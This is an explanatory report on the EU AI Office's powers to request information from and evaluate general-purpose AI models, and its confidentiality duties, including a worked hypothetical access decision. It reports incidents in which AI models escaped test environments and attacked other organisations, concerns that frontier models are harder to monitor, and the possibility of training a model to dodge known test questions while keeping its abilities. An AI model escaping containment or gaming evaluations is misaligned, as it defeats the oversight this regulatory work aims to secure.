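# The EU AI Office's powers to examine general-purpose AI models, and its duty to keep what it learns confidential

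## The AI Office, the models it supervises and the secrets at stake

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that supervises general-purpose AI models. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many kinds of work, and other companies build them into their own products. The Office works under the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which EU legislators amended in July 2026. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand documents from the companies that develop these models, order access to the models, and fine companies that refuse. It must keep the developers' business secrets confidential.

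Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. They also interest people who think about international agreements on AI, because inspectors under such an agreement would have to learn enough about a privately owned model to judge it, and the owner would have to give them access without losing what makes the model valuable. The EU now has written rules for both inspection and confidentiality.

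### A department of the Commission

The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) set up the Office inside the European Commission's department for digital policy. The Office follows that department's annual management plan and draws its officials from the department's staff. Unlike the European Medicines Agency, for example, it is not a legal person in its own right.

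Article 3(47) of the AI Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission, and any mention of the Office in the Act counts as a mention of the Commission. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the chapter on general-purpose models, and requires it to entrust the work to the Office. The Office's staff can therefore draft the questions and run the tests, but the Commission decides whether to order a model opened or impose a fine. The wording now in force appears in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act that includes the July changes.

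The 2024 decision that gave the Office its investigative tasks also made it responsible for speeding up the use of trustworthy AI and helping the EU's competitiveness, so one department both polices the industry and promotes it. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists six units, including one for AI safety and another for innovation and policy coordination. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, the Commission's technology chief Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit. Christoph thinks this is too few, and cites a recommendation from the organisation Pour Demain that supervision of general-purpose models alone should have at least 160 people by 2030.

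### Why supervision sits at EU level

National authorities enforce the Act for most AI systems, but the AI Office takes over where a company builds a system on its own model. For general-purpose models, the legislators chose a single supervisor, partly to build up central expertise. Recital 148 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), one of the explanatory paragraphs that open the law, calls for a structure that can do this. Few people know how to test a frontier model, and 27 authorities would have had to compete for them.

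Experience with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also supports central supervision. 27 national authorities enforce it, and Christoph notes that critics have called some of them underfunded and inconsistent. Dividing supervision in the same way would have been awkward for a model that its developer offers to the whole EU through one interface.

Central supervision also helps keep source code and weights secret, because providers would hand them to one supervisor, whereas 27 might each have asked for a copy. The arrangement does have a gap, because Article 53 also requires providers to have their technical documentation ready for national authorities that ask for it, and Article 88(2) lets those authorities ask the Commission to use its powers where this would help them with their own tasks.

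### Which models, and whose

*General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from the European Commission, quotes the legal definition of a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into a variety of other systems or applications, however its developer sells it. As a rough guide, recital 98 of the Act points to models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, in which the model learns to predict parts of the data from other parts. Parameters are the numbers adjusted during training, and nearly all of them are weights. A model becomes an AI system once somebody adds further components, such as a user interface.

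Stricter rules apply to the most advanced general-purpose models, and to others with an equivalent impact, because they could cause harm on a large scale. The Act calls this danger systemic risk. The Commission's examples include easier development of chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over autonomous models. Because nobody can measure such a risk directly, the Act uses the amount of computation used in training as a proxy. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps.

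A common rule of thumb gives a feel for that number. Training takes about six operations for every parameter and every token, a token being a word or fragment of a word in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 operations,

which puts it almost exactly on the line. The Commission, relying on estimates from 2024, put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros.

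A provider whose model meets the threshold, or will meet it, must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold for other reasons, such as its number of users or its access to tools. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, the 60 independent experts who advise the Office.

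It is doubtful that 10^25 is still the right threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that observers expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months. The Commission had not promised an update, and the July amendments left the figure unchanged. A threshold that covers too many models burdens their developers and gives the Office's forty-odd safety staff more models to watch.

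The duties fall on the provider, which is the company, public authority or other body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, for money or for free. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. Offering the model for download counts, as does offering access through an API, a software interface that lets customers send inputs and receive outputs. So does building the model into the provider's own product and offering that product in the EU. Whether the Act covers models that never leave the company is disputed, and Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that it may.

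Article 2 applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Before doing so, a provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it, who keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years and to whom the AI Office can address questions. Only providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from this requirement. The representative gives the Commission a contact in the EU, though the model's weights and the provider's engineers may well be elsewhere.

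### What providers must write down

The AI Office's inspections depend partly on the records that providers have to keep. Article 53 covers all general-purpose models. The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and on the results of its evaluations, and must give this to the AI Office on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect rights holders who have reserved their works, and must publish a summary of the content it used for training. A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence, with the weights and architecture public, is exempt from the first two duties unless the model has systemic risk.

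Article 55 places further duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. They must also secure the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on, a duty that The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) describes as protection against theft and misuse. A provider that does all this properly ends up with a thorough written account of its model's weaknesses.

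The Code of Practice turns these general duties into detailed commitments. Independent experts drafted it with input from around a thousand stakeholders, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code's chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53, and its chapter on safety and security corresponds to Article 55.

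Signatories of the safety chapter write a Safety and Security Framework describing how they manage systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes one part of it, in which the company must set out who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance. An inspector can use this to identify whom to question.

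The Commission lists 21 signatories to the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. TechInformed reported that Meta found the code too restrictive and that xAI accused it of overreach. TechInformed also found no Chinese company among the first signatories, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are not on the current list.

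A company that does not sign the code of practice has the same duties under the Act as one that does, and has to show compliance "through other means", as the European Commission's *General FAQ* puts it. Christoph adds that it can expect more numerous and more detailed requests for information. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

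Providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but enforcement began only on 2 August 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the year between as a grace period in which providers could work with the Office. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Article 111(3) gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025. This later deadline probably matters little for frontier models, which developers replace within months.

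### What a developer wants to keep secret

The weights are the finished product, so a copy works as well as the original, and anyone with enough computing power can run it. Source code is the human-readable software that trains, runs or safeguards the model. It is less useful to a thief on its own, because turning it into a model also takes data and a great deal of computing power. But it can show a rival how the developer solved problems that may have taken months of failed experiments.

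Training methods and the data mix (which sources the developer used, in what proportions and with what filtering) fit on a few pages or in one engineer's memory, which makes them harder to guard than a huge file of weights. The public summary of training content reveals some of the data mix, but developers can keep the exact proportions private. Evaluation results are sensitive because they record where the model fails and what dangerous things it can do. Details of a developer's security arrangements are sensitive because they would help someone break in.

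The Commission can require access to much of this. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the detailed rules for examining models, lists source code, weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model among the things a provider may have to open to examination. Some developers have more to lose than others. One that publishes its weights no longer has to keep them secret, but it may still guard its data mix and training code closely.

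A 2016 EU directive protects information as a trade secret if people in the field do not generally know it or have easy access to it, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Information that becomes public no longer meets the first of these conditions and loses its protection. Unlike a patent, which gives an inventor exclusive rights to a published invention for up to twenty years, a trade secret gives its holder no exclusive right. A court may award damages against whoever leaked a training method, but it cannot make the method secret again. Giving a secret to an authority bound by confidentiality does not in itself make it public, but providers worry that it could be disclosed afterwards, for instance if officials leave a revealing paragraph in a published decision.

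The harm described so far is commercial. It falls on the developer, and money can at least in principle make up for it. Stolen weights also do a second kind of harm, which falls mostly on other people. As long as a model runs only on its provider's servers, the provider can watch for abuse, close accounts and repair weak safeguards. A thief with a copy faces none of these controls and can retrain the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The Commission makes a related point in its questions and answers, which say that users can more easily get around or remove a model's safeguards once the model is open. Under Article 93 the Commission can ask a provider to recall a model, but the provider cannot recall a stolen copy.

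Commercial harm and harm to the public often come from the leak of different documents. The mix of data used to train a model may be very valuable to a competitor but pose little danger to the public, while a plan for protecting the model's weights has almost no market value but could be the most dangerous document in the file. A legal duty of confidentiality works reasonably well on officials and experts who have careers to lose, but it does not stop a foreign intelligence service. Protection against that threat has to come from where the material is stored and how few people can access it.

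## Demanding documents and information

Asking for documents is the mildest of the Commission's powers over providers, and the first it used. To make a request, the Commission needs staff who know what to ask and can tell when an answer is evasive, but it does not need a laboratory or access to the model.

### How a request works

The European Union's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024) lets the Commission ask a provider for the documentation it has drawn up to meet Articles 53 and 55, and for "any additional information" the Commission needs to judge whether the provider complies with the Act. The second category is much wider. The Commission can require answers to its questions, so a provider cannot simply reply that no such document exists. The Commission could ask for the log of a failed safety test, or for the emails in which managers decided to release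 a model.

Officials may demand only information that is necessary for judging compliance, so they could not use Article 91 to collect training methods for the benefit of European companies, even though their department also promotes the industry. In practice this limit is probably loose, because almost anything about how a company built its model has some bearing on its duties under Article 55.

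It is less clear whether the Commission can use Article 91 to demand source code. Article 91 does not exclude it, but Article 92, on model evaluations, expressly covers source code and requires the Commission to adopt a formal decision to get it. A provider that received a request for its code under Article 91, without such a decision, could reasonably argue that the Commission should have used Article 92.

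The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it sends a request. The Act does not define the term, and a provider has no right to such a dialogue. The Office can use it to learn which records exist and what the company calls them, so that it can ask better questions. Under the procedural regulation, in which the European Commission set the detailed rules for its investigations, the Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine. An invitation to a structured dialogue also restarts this period, as does an information request. The outer limit is ten years, not counting time that a case spends in court.

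The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information the Commission wants, the deadline, and the fines for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The provider can check each question against the stated purpose. The procedural regulation sets no minimum time for answering a request, whereas a provider has at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings (the Commission's written case against it). A provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline, and the Commission then considers whether the delay would harm its investigation. Providers send their replies electronically with a qualified electronic signature, which EU law treats like a handwritten one. The Commission treats a file that will not open or that contains malware as not received, and gives the sender a chance to fix it.

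Only the provider or its representative has to answer a request. If the provider is a company, the people with legal authority to act for it must answer. Lawyers may send the reply, but the client remains fully responsible if it is wrong. Article 91 does not let the Commission question others, such as the cloud company that hosted a training run or the outside laboratory that tested the model. In competition cases, by contrast, it can also question a company's customers, suppliers and rivals.

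The scientific panel can also prompt a request for information. If it gives the Commission a "duly substantiated request", the Commission may write to the provider, provided the information is necessary for the panel's tasks and the demand is proportionate. The panel cannot write to a provider itself, and the Commission may refuse its request. Because the panel's tasks include warning of systemic risks and advising on how to test for them, it can ask the Commission to seek information about a worrying capability before anyone suspects the provider of breaking a rule.

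### What is in the file

Annex XI of the Act lists what the technical documentation for a general-purpose model must contain, at a level of detail that suits the model's size and risk:

- the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can go into, its acceptable-use policy, licence, release date and methods of distribution
- its architecture, number of parameters, and forms of input and output
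- the design and training process, including the methods, the main choices and the reasons for them, and what the model is meant to optimise
- the data for training, testing and validation: its type, origin and quantity, how the provider obtained, selected and filtered it, and how the provider looked for unsuitable sources and bias
- the computation and time that training took, and the known or estimated energy consumption.

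Providers of models with systemic risk must add a detailed account of how they evaluated the model and what they found. They must also describe any adversarial testing, by their own staff or by outsiders, and any later adaptation of the model, such as fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose or behaviour). Where applicable, they must explain how the software components around the model fit together.

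Providers keep all this ready and hand it over when the AI Office asks. Companies that have signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice also send the Office their Safety and Security Framework, and a Safety and Security Model Report for each model, without waiting for a request. The Model Report describes the model, sets out the company's risk assessment and safeguards, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. It also includes any available reports from outside evaluators and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Signatories may black out parts of a Model Report only where national security law requires it.

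| Material | Who supplies it | When the AI Office gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a model meets the systemic-risk threshold | Its provider | Within two weeks |
| Reports of serious incidents | Providers of models with systemic risk | Without undue delay; the Code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Safety and Security Framework | Signatories of the safety chapter | Within five business days of confirming it |
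| Model Report | Signatories of the safety chapter | By the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if an interim report comes first |
| Annex XI documentation | All providers except those with the open-source exemption | On request |
| Other information needed to assess compliance | Any provider | On request |

Companies that did not sign the Code, such as Meta, have no standing commitment to send the Office a framework or a Model Report. The Office has to ask them for any equivalent documents it wants, which is one reason they can expect more requests than signatories.

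### The first requests and what followed

The Commission sent the first requests on 24 August 2026, and the public learned of them two days later from an interview Virkkunen gave to Euractiv. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked how developers protect their models, and the buildings and machines that house them, so that neither people nor AI can steal a model. It also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen said some providers had not received these questions because the Office had already been in close talks with them for months.

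The Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions on the subject. Euractiv presents these questions as a separate exercise. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes something closer to a common questionnaire, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. The two accounts are compatible if the Commission varied its letters by recipient, but it appears not to have published them.

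The Commission was slow to name the recipients of its information requests. In August, Virkkunen confirmed only that they included some developers of the "most advanced" models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked. On 1 September, Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that dozens of companies had received requests and quoted Virkkunen's written promise to take every step needed to make them comply. Ten days later, a Commission spokesperson reminded reporters that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers this the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

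Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic in an October interview with European news agencies. She also mentioned several Chinese companies without naming them, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). In November, the Commission confirmed on its website that OpenAI and Anthropic had received information requests. The two companies were very likely among the August recipients. It is still unknown whether Google, Meta, Mistral or any particular Chinese developer received a request.

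The autumn requests to OpenAI and Anthropic were more pointed, and followed incidents in the summer in which the companies' models escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing the same report, says they had already handed over documents voluntarily but the AI Office found these insufficient. If that is right, it is a small piece of evidence that voluntary disclosure may not be enough, since both companies have signed the Code and had good reason to look cooperative.

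The scientific panel contributed some of the questions after a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October, and the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes them. The companies had to report every instance in which a model had breached containment and whether the EU was affected. They also had to explain what they had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. According to a news report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. It is unclear whether the panel made a formal request under Article 91 or, as seems more likely, only suggested questions for letters that the Office was already drafting.

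By 6 December the Commission had announced no findings or fines. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026). The same article, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and might open them in December or January. Formal proceedings could lead to a fine, but the procedural regulation lets the Commission use all its powers of inquiry before opening them.

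### What "simple request" means

Mätzler reports that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information", a term also used in EU competition law. Regulation 1/2003, the EU's main regulation on competition procedure, lets the Commission ask a company for information either by simple request or by formal decision. A company can ignore a simple request without penalty, but the Commission can fine it for giving an incorrect or misleading answer. If the Commission asks by formal decision, the company must answer, and the Commission can fine it for not doing so.

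The AI Act provides for only one kind of request. Article 91 obliges the provider to supply what the Commission asks for, and the procedural regulation does not add another kind. Article 101(1)(b) lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request under Article 91, or that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. These fines can apply whatever the title of the letter. Before the powers took effect, Virkkunen likewise told the European Parliament that requests for information "will become mandatory" in August 2026, according to Agence Europe.

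Some of the confusion comes from Article 91's list of what a request must contain, which mentions only the fines for bad answers, much like the rule for simple requests in competition law. A company that ignored a request could complain that nobody had warned it of a fine for not answering. Perhaps for that reason, the Commission seems to plan two steps. Euractiv reports that if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. Article 91 does not require a second request, but sending one would make it much easier to prove that the company's silence was intentional or at least negligent.

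The same test protects a provider that took proper care but still got a number wrong, because it acted neither intentionally nor negligently. A provider that answered in a hurry without checking its own records was probably negligent.

### What documents alone cannot establish

Nearly everything in the AI Office's file comes from the provider under examination, whose staff chose the tests, ran them and wrote up the results. The documents are still useful because they commit the provider to specific statements, and it can be fined if any of them is false.

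The Office can also check them against each other. Suppose a provider declares a model with 200 billion parameters, 15 trillion training tokens and 9 × 10^24 operations of training computation, just under the threshold for systemic risk. The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives

6 × 2 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^25 operations,

which is twice the declared figure and well over the threshold. There may be an innocent explanation, since some models use only part of their parameters for each token, but the Office would know what to ask next. The weakness of this check is that all three numbers come from the same source. A provider that wanted to stay below the threshold could lower them together. Energy consumption might have served as an independent check, because an electricity meter does not depend on what the provider writes about its model. But Annex XI lets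 a provider that does not know the figure estimate it from the computation used, and then it only repeats the same claim in different units.

When a model fails a dangerous task in an evaluation, it may be incapable of the task, or the testers may not have tried hard enough to get it to succeed. Better instructions, more attempts or some extra training might have changed the result. The random samples in a Model Report help a little, because a reader can see whether the test was serious, but they cannot show how the model would have done on a different test.

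Documents about security mostly describe rules, not whether staff follow them. A company can truthfully report that two people must approve every copy of the weights even if its engineers routinely get around the rule to save time. The Commission's question about every breach of containment has a similar limit, since a company can report only the breaches it noticed. If newer models are harder to monitor, the share that goes unnoticed may be growing. The Code also commits signatories to promoting a healthy risk culture, a measure the Commission examined in its October study of who is responsible for risk. A company's own description is poor evidence that it has kept this commitment.

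Training logs, incident tickets and internal messages are harder for a provider to shape than a report written for the regulator, because they date from before anyone knew that the Commission would ask. The phrase "any additional information" is broad enough to cover them. People outside the provider's management can also contradict its account. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a tool for whistleblowers, another for complaints, and a reporting channel for companies that build on a provider's model. These sources matter more under the AI Act than in a competition case, because the Act lets the Commission compel only the provider to answer an information request.

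In an open letter to EU leaders in November, three organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. According to Uuk's summary, they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computation and evaluation results, among other demands. This is unsurprising, since one of the three, Pour Demain, had already called for a larger AI Office, but the reliance on providers' declarations is a real gap. Testing a model is the best way to check a statement about what it can do, and the letter urges the Commission to follow its information requests with its own evaluations.

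## Ordering access to the model itself

If the Commission is still unsure what a model can do after reviewing documents, it can test the model, which the AI Act calls an evaluation. The Commission's own staff or outside experts carry out the evaluation, and the provider must give them access to the model, possibly including its source code and weights. The Commission has so far sent only information requests, so the written rules are still the main guide to how it may use this power.

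### When the Commission may evaluate a model

If the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate any general-purpose model to check whether its provider complies with the Act. The Office may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk at EU level, in particular after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. The panel can issue one when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk.

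To check compliance, the Commission must first request information and be able to explain why the answers were not enough. An evasive reply makes this easy to explain, so a provider that wants to keep officials away from its model has good reason to answer fully. The Commission can investigate a systemic risk without first requesting information. It does not strictly need an alert from the panel either, and could act on a serious incident report or a newspaper story.

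CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association of computer, communications and internet companies, argued that access to a model should be a last resort. The law already comes close to that for compliance checks, but not for systemic risks. Access probably should not be a last resort there, because the panel may be worried about a capability that the provider has never tested, in which case there are no test results to request.

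Before evaluating a model, the Office must consult the AI Board, but it need not follow the Board's view. Each member state has a representative on the Board, so national officials may learn that a model is under suspicion before its provider does.

The Office may also hold a structured dialogue with the provider before it requests access. Article 92 is more specific than Article 91 about what the dialogue covers, listing the provider's internal testing, safeguards against systemic risk, and other procedures for reducing such risks. BSA (2026), which lobbies for software companies including OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted to make the dialogue compulsory because existing documents might answer the Office's questions and make access unnecessary. The dialogue remained optional. Making it compulsory would have slowed urgent cases and given every provider advance notice of what the evaluators wanted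 to test.

The request for access must state its legal basis, its purpose and reasons, the period within which the provider must give access, and the fines for failing to do so. A provider that ignores an information request might complain that the law did not require the Commission to warn it of fines for doing so, but a provider that refuses access cannot.

### What an access decision contains

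Article 92 mentions access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but leaves the details to the procedural regulation. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Enforcement of AI models’ rules in preparation by EU Commission* that the Commission planned to cover investigations, evaluations, confidentiality and sanctions in a single act that drew on precedents. The Commission published a draft on 12 March 2026, took comments until 9 April and adopted the final text on 20 July. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, eight days after the Commission's powers began to apply.

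Article 2(1) of the regulation requires the access decision to specify the technical means, tools and components that the provider must make available, and the conditions, including the deadline. The decision may also set minimum technical requirements, for example for latency (the delay before the model responds) and throughput (how much work it can do in a given time).

The second paragraph requires the access to be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. It may include:

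- use of the model through an API
- "internal access", which the regulation does not define but which presumably means using the model inside the company's own systems
- the source code
- the model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state during an interaction, which could cover hidden instructions, stored memory or the model's intermediate calculations.

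The decision can allow evaluators to work with the model's weights on the provider's own machines, so that the provider does not have to hand over a copy.

The Commission may also ask for every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, or more. If a few engineers can run an unreleased version of the model with its safeguards off, the Commission can ask to do the same. It might even ask for something no employee has, such as a version made specially for the test, though the provider could object that building something new goes beyond giving access. The AI Office has also sought experts' advice on what the European Commission's *Call for participants* for a workshop calls "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk. The phrase suggests evaluators who work inside the developer's organisation.

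Providers must ensure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes an appropriate evaluation. Many ordinary protections could do so, such as limits on requests per minute, suspension of accounts that ask about weapons, or terms of use that forbid adversarial testing. A provider would have to lift these for the evaluators where they materially impeded the evaluation, but it would not have to remove every inconvenience.

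The third paragraph concerns logging. The fourth requires the provider to give access without undue delay and within the deadline, so that the Commission can reach all the elements of the model necessary for the evaluation. A modern AI product has many parts, and if a provider opened the model but withheld the filter that screens its answers, the evaluators might be unable to tell whether the model or the filter had blocked a dangerous request.

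The limits on access are fairly weak. The means of access must be "appropriate" and the elements "necessary", and Article 78 of the Act, as CCIA Europe pointed out, confines the authorities to data strictly necessary for their work. A provider can use these limits to argue that officials do not need its weights when an API would be enough. But neither the Act nor the regulation ranks the types of access, and the Commission initially decides what it needs.

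### Switching off the logs

A log is an automatic record of who used a system, when, and for what. The Commission may require a provider to disable any logging that could track or record the Commission's access to the model, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, supports the rule because a provider that watched the Commission's tests could change the model's behaviour to suit them. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. A provider that knew the test questions could easily train the model to refuse them while leaving the underlying ability intact, and the Commission would then have to write new tests. The provider could also learn from the log what the Commission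 suspected.

The objection is that providers use the same records to catch thieves. CCIA Europe argued that the rule conflicts with providers' security duty under Article 55(1)(d), and that data protection authorities, cybersecurity agencies or financial regulators may also require the records. The first conflict seems manageable, since the Commission could hardly fine a provider for a security gap it had ordered itself. The second is harder, because the Commission cannot waive another authority's rules.

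BSA worried that evaluators could misuse their access, because without logs a provider cannot check that they used it only for the stated purpose. BSA also found no basis for the rule in Article 92, which does not mention logging. The Commission can reply that Article 92(6) requires it to set the "detailed arrangements and the conditions" for evaluations, but no court has yet decided the question.

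In its *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026), the Actuarial Association of Europe notes that inspectors normally keep a record of what they examined. Without one, the Commission may struggle to prove which tests it ran if it later acts against the provider. The Commission could and should keep its own log, but Article 2 does not require it to.

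Much of this conflict goes away if a decision distinguishes between the content of the tests and the traffic they generate. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up

5 × 10^11 × 2 bytes = 1 terabyte.

A thousand-word answer is about 6 kilobytes, so 100,000 test answers would total 600 megabytes, or 0.06% of the size of the weights. An alarm that measured only how much data left the provider's servers could therefore detect someone copying the weights without recording any test questions. The words "to the extent necessary" support using such an alarm, because the Commission would find it hard to show that it needed to switch off a record that revealed nothing about its tests. The logging protocol BSA proposed, which both sides would agree on, and the controlled test environments CCIA Europe suggested could both work this way. If the Commission took a copy of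 the weights, the provider's logs could no longer protect that copy.

### An invented case, from warning to decision

Suppose a company called Boreal offers a model with systemic risk in the EU. Independent researchers report that the model can break into company networks with almost no human help. The scientific panel finds the report credible and sends the AI Office a qualified alert.

The Office reads in Boreal's Model Report that the model refused 97% of hacking tasks in the company's tests. This shows that the safeguards usually work, but it provides almost no evidence of what the model could do without them. The Office consults the AI Board and then holds a structured dialogue with Boreal, which confirms that it never ran these tasks on a version without safeguards. The Commission then adopts an access decision.

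| Element | Rule | What Boreal's decision contains |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 92(4) | Article 92(1)(b), investigation of a systemic risk, and Article 92(3), access |
| Purpose | Article 92(4) | To find out whether the model can break into a protected network unaided |
| Reasons | Article 92(4) | The panel's alert, and the lack of any test without safeguards |
| Deadline | Article 92(4); Article 2(1) of the regulation | API access within 10 working days, the rest within 25 |
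| Fines | Article 92(4) | A warning that Boreal risks a fine under Article 101 if it fails to give access |
| Technical means and tools | Article 2(1) | An API, and a secure workspace on Boreal's own servers |
| Components | Article 2(1) | The released model, a version that does not refuse, the filter that screens requests, and the weights, for retraining inside the workspace |
| Conditions | Article 2(1) | Eight weeks of access for six named evaluators, who may not copy the weights out |
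| Technical requirements (optional) | Article 2(1) | At least 200 sessions at once |
| Logging (optional) | Article 2(3) | Boreal stops recording questions and answers but keeps records of logins and data volume |

The requirement for 200 sessions may look like a detail, but it could decide whether the evaluation is possible. Suppose the evaluators have 400 tasks and want 50 attempts at each, with half an hour per attempt. That makes

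400 × 50 × 0.5 = 10,000 hours of work for the model.

The evaluation takes 50 hours with 200 sessions running at once. If Boreal gave the Commission an ordinary customer account with five sessions, the evaluation would take 2,000 hours, or almost twelve weeks nonstop, and the evaluators would run out of time.

Boreal would probably contest access to its weights. It could argue that API access to a version without refusals would answer the Commission's question. The Commission might reply that a thief could retrain a stolen model, so it needs to know what retraining would add. Boreal could then offer to retrain the model as the evaluators instruct, without giving them the weights. If the results were as good as those from direct access, the Commission would find it harder to defend direct access as appropriate.

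### What changed between the draft and the final text

The draft of March 2026 already contained most of the access types. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on digital marketing, singled out employee-level access as going well beyond ordinary regulatory inspections. It also quoted an early objection from AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, that this standard would vary between providers. The objection is fair, because a company that gave many of its staff access to the weights would have had to give the Commission more access than a company that restricted them.

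| Request | Who made it | Did the Commission agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove source code and weights from the list | BSA | No |
| Remove access at employee level | BSA | No, and the final text allows more than employees have |
| Limit access to what is necessary and proportionate | BSA, Actuarial Association of Europe | In part: access must be "appropriate to the objectives" |
| Use APIs first and anything deeper only as a last resort | CCIA Europe | No |
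| Let evaluators inspect the system's state but not change it | BSA | No, but the final text ties changes to an interaction with the model |
| Remove or narrow the logging rule | BSA, CCIA Europe, Actuarial Association of Europe | In part: providers may have to disable logging but no longer to "remove" it |
| Limit infrastructure access to what the provider owns or controls | BSA | No |
| Consult providers on how to share data in real time | CCIA Europe | In part: the Commission may invite proposals |
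| Cover versions of the model without safeguards | Uuk | Not expressly |
| Allow longer evaluations for riskier models | Uuk | No, the Commission decides on the length each time |
| Make outside experts declare their interests | Uuk | Yes |

Industry won small changes of wording but none of the deletions it asked for. The draft logging rule might have required a provider to remove the recording software from its systems. The provider now only has to switch the software off, which makes it easier to turn back on afterwards. The draft already contained the limit to what is "necessary".

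Providers probably find the phrase about changing the system's state more reassuring. BSA had feared that officials might alter the behaviour of a model while customers were using it. Under the final wording, the change takes place "during interaction with the model", which fits a test session much better than a change to the public service.

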